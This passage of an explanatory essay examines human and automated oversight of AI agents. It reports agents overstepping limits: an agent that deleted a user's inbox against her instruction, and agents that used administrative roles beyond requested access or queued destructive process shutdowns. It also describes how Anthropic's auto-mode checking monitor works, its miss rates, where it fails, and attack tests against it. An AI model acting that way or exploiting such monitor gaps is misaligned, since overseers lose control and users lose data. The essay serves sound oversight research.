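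Yue thought the agent had lost her instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Her real inbox was big enough to fill it, so the software compressed the earlier text into a shorter version, a step known as compaction, and her instruction disappeared. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* gives the same explanation and adds that she had given the instruction only in the main chat.

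The agent gave a different account. When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But she had just repeated the instruction in her question, so the reply is poor evidence of what the agent had in its context when it deleted the emails.

An instruction is text in the model's context, and it works only as long as it stays there and the model gives it enough weight. An enforced limit is a check in the surrounding software that blocks an action regardless of what the model does. Yue could have given the agent email access that let it read messages but not delete them, and compaction wouldn't have affected that limit. After the incident, the agent saved her rule to a memory file, which survives compaction, but the rule is an instruction, so the model could still give it too little weight.

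Her orders to stop had a similar weakness, because the model had to interpret them too. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told her afterwards that OpenClaw has a built-in response to the one-word message "stop". If so, she had an enforced way to interrupt the agent and didn't know it.

This is one person's experience, and she called it a rookie mistake, but the arrangement is common. The interviewed developers also relied mainly on prompts. One had noticed an agent doing things he hadn't asked for after 30 minutes to an hour, and he put this down to too much context. He also kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Such a list is much closer to an enforced limit in the agent's settings, where the application checks it before each action, than in a prompt.

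Enforced limits can fail too, because the software has to recognise the action it is supposed to stop. Yan also built a working version of the rules, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and uses a language model to sort each tool into categories from its name and description. In a test with 120 tools, simulated "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked and stopped 4% of those they should have let through. A limit on the account avoids this problem because the mail server can apply it without interpreting what the agent is trying to do. The engineer could give her agent a database login without permission to delete tables, which would block the deletion even if it were inside a Python script.

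### When to take control back

People can also decide in advance when to step in. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Haoze Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026; not the Yan of the rules experiment) presents a mathematical model of a project that can run in two ways. Either a person directs the work with help from AI, which is more reliable but costs more, or the agent works alone. The supervisor decides when to switch between the two and how much effort to spend on checking while she is in charge.

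The model starts from the idea that an agent's errors come in clusters. In one recorded session, a coding agent looked for a file in the wrong place and later reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had already seen the setup in the code. An early error can mislead the agent's later steps. In simplified form, with one kind of error,

error rate = baseline rate + (1 − checking effort) × what remains of the effect of past errors

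Suppose the engineer's agent makes one error every 100 minutes on average, a baseline rate of 0.01 a minute. Each error adds 0.05 to the rate, and this addition halves every ten minutes. Just after an error the rate is 0.06, or one error every 17 minutes. After an hour without another error, it is almost back to the baseline. If she checks with an effort of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, the rate after an error is only 0.03. She should therefore take over after a run of errors and hand the work back after a period without them.

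There is some evidence that errors cluster. Yan and colleagues analysed 163 recorded coding sessions and 950 runs of a separate benchmark, and found that models that took account of past errors predicted later ones better than models that didn't. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and the error labels for the coding sessions are provisional. Better prediction doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since a difficult stretch of work could produce several errors.

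The rest of the results come from simulations. A program that learned when to switch control between the person and the agent got a better overall score, counting quality, risk and cost, than either leaving the agent alone or keeping the person in charge throughout. The person's share of the time in charge depended heavily on the simulation's settings. It was 0.9% when errors had half their normal effect on later errors, and 73.6% when they had 1.5 times their normal effect. Raising the fixed cost of having the person in charge from 25% below its normal value to 25% above reduced the person's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. The simulation had to assume these quantities, and anyone using such a rule would need to know them for their own work.

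The model also assumes that the supervisor's checks stop errors from spreading, but Anthropic's testers did this badly. It assumes that she doesn't tire, and that taking over is as easy after five hours of the agent's work as after five minutes. The out-of-the-loop research suggests that taking over would be harder after the longer gap, because she would have more to catch up on. If so, a fixed schedule of short visits might work better than waiting for errors.

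Yan and colleagues also assume that the person sees every error as soon as it happens. The drone operators in Cummings and Mitchell's study often failed to notice that a drone needed them, and an agent's mistakes are usually harder to spot. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that errors would build up if the person noticed them late, and that this could make it worthwhile for her to stay in charge for longer.

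Finally, the supervisor can't take over instantly. She chooses how urgently to take over, but the exact moment is partly random. If the average wait is ten minutes, she has about a 3% chance of gaining control within 20 seconds, so the customer table would almost certainly be gone. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which their model leaves out, and that permissions and separate environments should remain the first line of defence. The engineer would do better to protect the table by limiting what the agent's login can do, and to keep a takeover rule for errors that build up slowly.

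## Should software take over the checking?

Permission limits, such as a login that cannot delete tables, stop only the actions that someone thought to forbid. A person or a program still has to judge the others as they come up, and people do this badly while doing their own work. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode, in which another AI model checks the agent's actions, blocked 89%. One response is to have software do the checking, and another is to change the conditions in which people check.

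### How auto mode handles an action

Anthropic describes three routes an action can take in auto mode. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions that the user's narrow rules allow run immediately. Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because the developer can see and undo them later. Everything else goes to the checking model, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the launch of more agents.

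The checking model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, it checks the action again, this time reasoning step by step. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, adding this second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true share missed by the two checks together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

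When the checking model blocks an action, the agent is told to look for a safer way, and it usually finds one or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If the agent is running unattended, the process stops instead. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that a user's "ask" and "never" rules still apply in auto mode. The engineer could therefore leave most actions to the checking model and still get a prompt whenever the agent uses the tool that writes to the customer database.

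On these figures, software tells dangerous actions from harmless ones far better than people do. Catching 83% of dangerous actions with 0.4% false alarms gives a d′ of about 3.6, compared with about 1.8 for the best-informed volunteers in the invoice experiment and about 0.8 for Anthropic's testers. The comparison is rough, because each group judged different actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, as before, the checking model would have a five-in-six chance of catching it. It would also block about four harmless actions, which the agent would have to try again. A person reading all 1,000 requests carefully would need more than nine hours.

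At that false-alarm rate, about 5,000 harmless actions would produce 20 mistaken blocks. A user who gets control back is therefore probably facing real trouble or a task that the checking model keeps misjudging, and both are sensible uses of her attention. This is also the situation Bainbridge warned about, because she may be returning to a session that has run for hours without her and has now gone wrong.

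Anthropic reports three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. In another, the agent tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. These cases show that the check is useful, but a company will naturally publish its successes.

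Outside tests of auto mode provide less evidence than they seem to. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tried 72 attacks ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with no permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or fewer than one in 720. Because almost every attack failed without auto mode, the test couldn't show how much auto mode contributed. A more demanding trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, used attacks designed to find the check's weaknesses. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

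### Harm in flagged sessions

The best evidence from real work is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The grading model scored harm from 0 (overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (leaking a company's entire source code), and these figures cover scores of 7 or more. Auto mode also did better at every other level of harm that Anthropic tested.

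Flagged sessions are not a random sample, so the result could change depending on how often the safety systems flagged sessions in each mode. Anthropic doesn't publish those rates. Suppose users ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 100 of the manual ones, about six of which contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 260 auto mode sessions, about six of those contained serious harm, and the modes were equally safe. If they flagged only 50, about one contained serious harm, and auto mode was roughly five times safer.

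The grading may also favour auto mode. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined when it built the setting, the checking model had identified the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. A grading model could make the same mistake about the same session and record the harm as requested by the user. AI judges have a mixed record. Richard and colleagues cite the first benchmark to compare judges of agents' work with experts, in which no judge did well on every kind of task, and evidence that a judge's verdict can change when the scoring instructions are reworded without changing their meaning.

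Finally, users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been more skilled or doing safer work. Auto mode has been the default for individual and team subscribers since August. Many of them will never have thought about the setting, and their sessions may go differently.

The experiment with the testers avoids these problems because auto mode and the testers judged the same commands. Together, the two comparisons make a good case that auto mode is safer than approval as most people practise it, but neither compares auto mode with a careful reviewer.

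### High-stakes changes

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. One reason is that the checking model, in its original design, received the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the checking model into a bad decision.

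Suppose the engineer had written, "Move the customers to the new system, then remove the old table." The agent's command to delete the table would match her instruction, so the checking model would have good reason to allow it. The checking model doesn't receive the results containing the record counts, which show that 40 customers are missing. Anthropic has since given it some facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a command would discard unsaved code, but no list of such facts will cover every case.

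A much simpler script would do better here. It could compare the two record counts and block the deletion unless they match, without having to judge what the engineer meant. Richard and colleagues say testers may still be able to support claims about rules that software enforces before an agent's action runs, provided someone can state the rule exactly. "Never delete a table whose copy has fewer records" is exact enough, unlike "Migrate the customers safely."

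An agent and its checker may also share weaknesses. Anthropic originally ran the checking model on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so one Claude model was checking another. Richard and colleagues warn that systems built on the same underlying model can fail together for the same reason. A second, different check should help, but a typical person provides only a weak one. Anthropic's testers refused about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with about 15% of those it caught.

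### Making people better at checking

Anthropic's testers approved commands as most users do, with little help. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers and employers should give the reviewer's attention as much care as the agent's abilities, and list more than 20 ways to do so. The table gives examples from all six of their categories, and its first two rows belong to the same category.

| Remedy | What it could mean for the engineer |
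|---|---|
| Deliberate pauses | The agent stops before the deletion and can't continue until she has opened the record counts |
| Stating a view or reasons first | She writes down what the approval assumes, such as a complete copy and a working backup |
| Asking for fewer, better-chosen decisions | The agent finishes a whole stage of the copying and then shows her all its changes together |
| Rotation, breaks and shifts | She reviews agents in the morning, and a colleague takes over in the afternoon |
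| Practice without AI | She does one migration in ten by hand |
| Measuring reviewers | Her company sometimes plants a bad request and records whether she refuses it |
| Separating roles | Someone with no stake in finishing on time approves the deletion |

The paper mainly makes proposals and reports few results. It does report early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance on AI, such as those that make them think before they accept an answer. Most Claude Code users have already opted out of at least some permission prompts, so people would probably turn off a pause that annoyed them unless their employer locked the setting.

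Another remedy is to have people answer before they see the AI's advice. This is supposed to prevent anchoring, but in *Raising the Stakes* people still sometimes dropped a correct first answer when the AI disagreed. The remedy is harder to use with agents, because a supervisor often learns that there is a decision to make only when the agent proposes an action. She can form an independent view only of the actions she foresees, which brings her back to approving plans and writing rules.

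Breaks restore attention, as they did for the people who watched Mackworth's clock. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so rotating reviewers to keep them rested would help only a little.

Practising without AI may not be enough to prevent skill loss. If relying on AI caused the drop in detection in the Polish colonoscopy study, doing nearly half the colonoscopies without it didn't prevent the drop. Doctors who deliberately practise might do better than doctors who just had no AI that day, but doing one migration in ten without AI may still be too little.

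Measuring reviewers is the best developed of these ideas. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. Either could mean attention is slipping, but people also get faster as they learn the work and reject fewer actions as the agent improves. Planted errors avoid this ambiguity because the company knows the right answer. Anthropic's experiment in effect gave each of 1,053 people one planted error.

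Measuring one person takes much longer. If a company plants one bad request in every 100 and the engineer answers 100 a day, she will see ten in two working weeks. Someone who catches 80% of bad requests will nearly always refuse at least six of the ten, but someone who catches 60% will also do so more often than not. The company would need months to tell them apart. The planted requests might still help in the meantime, because people miss signals more often when they are rare. If one real request in 1,000 is bad, planting one in 100 makes bad requests about 11 times as common.

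Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. For example, an engineer who knows her company times her reviews can wait half a minute before clicking.

If the engineer needs two minutes to check the counts and write down her reasons, 100 requests would take more than three hours of her day. She can do this for a few requests, but something else has to handle the rest. Mitchell and colleagues accept this, and their list includes automated checks for anything that needs no judgement. They disagree with supporters of full automation about whether people should stay able to do work that software now checks, even when doing so is slower and costs money.

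### When the check fails

Suppose a team's agents attempt one seriously harmful action a month. A check that misses 11% to 17% of them would let one through about every six to nine months. By then the engineer may not have examined a deletion for half a year. She has to work out what happened, which backup is sound, and whether the agents' later work depends on the missing data. Knight Capital's staff faced a similar job with software they no longer fully understood, and one of their repairs made things worse.

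People also need to understand the work before anything fails. Auto mode lets a company define which servers and code repositories to trust, which kinds of action to block and which exceptions to make. An engineer who doesn't know where the customer records are can't write those rules well. Someone must also notice if the check starts letting more through, because the check gives no sign of it. Bainbridge raised the same problem about automatic alarms.

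Supporters of automation can reply that developers lose little understanding when approval prompts are removed, because someone who approves 97% of requests isn't learning how a migration works. This seems right. People learn by planning the work, doing some of it and reading the results, and auto mode leaves more time for all three.

They may not use the time that way. Anthropic reports that, among its team and enterprise customers, people using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Some of the difference may come from the kind of developer who adopts it. But if auto mode causes the rest, at least part of the saved time goes into producing more code, which somebody then has to review. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers remove targets that reward sheer output. The company that asked its engineers to double their pull requests shows how strong the pressure from such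 targets can be.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law assumes that a person can oversee the system. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The system must enable those people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
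- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar, so that it halts in a safe state

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

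None of this applies yet. The original start date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

The engineer's coding agent probably falls outside Article 14 even then. The Act sorts most systems by their intended purpose, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would be more likely to be covered. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, having a person involved doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. The guidelines would also treat agents that work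 together towards a high-risk purpose as one system, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by splitting the work between agents.

Apart from the rule on biometric matches, nothing in Article 14 requires a person to approve each action. A system that uses an automated check like auto mode could presumably comply, as long as people can still follow, override and stop it.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that people can do this with agents. The article depends on an overseer being able to make sense of the system's behaviour in real time, and on it being feasible to halt or reverse the system. A stop button won't restore the customer table, and a migration stopped halfway may not be in a safe state. They also find a gap in the Act. Providers must build in oversight measures or specify them for the companies that use the system, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige those companies to implement the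 specified measures, though it does require them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Awareness of automation bias also seems a weak safeguard, and a warning in the instructions does little for someone who has to answer many requests quickly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of incidents with agents were more likely than others to approve actions without looking closely. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

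Regulators will also find it hard to tell whether a company complies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily address a requirement for "effective" oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists and works, but finding out whether people press it in time requires an experiment.

### Whether an operator's presence shows that oversight works

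Armed forces have the same difficulty. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. Two months later, Richard and colleagues published a review of 240 documented practices for testing military systems. They identified eight assumptions that established methods depend on and argued that AI agents weaken all of them.

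Treating a human operator as a control assumes that the operator has an accurate picture of the system and the awareness, authority and time to prevent unacceptable behaviour. Agents make each of these harder to ensure. Their workings are opaque, their behaviour can change as they accumulate memories, and events move faster when they delegate to one another, which leaves less time to step in. Richard and colleagues conclude that having an operator present is not, by itself, evidence of oversight.

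They don't propose a way to supply that evidence. It would take experiments with people, which the testing methods they reviewed don't include, and they call this the largest gap they found. Testers also need to know how reliable a system is before they can judge whether an operator trusts it too much, and an agent with a memory can become more or less reliable without anyone updating its software.

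The review covers public documents, mostly from the US, Britain and NATO, and classified work may have filled some of the gaps. Its argument rests on the properties of agents, not on field trials, so it doesn't show that any particular operator is failing. It places the burden of proof on whoever claims that an operator is in control. That seems right, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command while nominally in control.

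Richard and colleagues suggest recording how often operators reject a recommendation and why. But an operator who never rejects one may have received no bad ones. Planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, would show whether operators catch them. In an exercise, trainers could include one plainly wrong order among those sent to an officer for approval at the pace of a real operation, then record whether she stopped it and how much time she had left.
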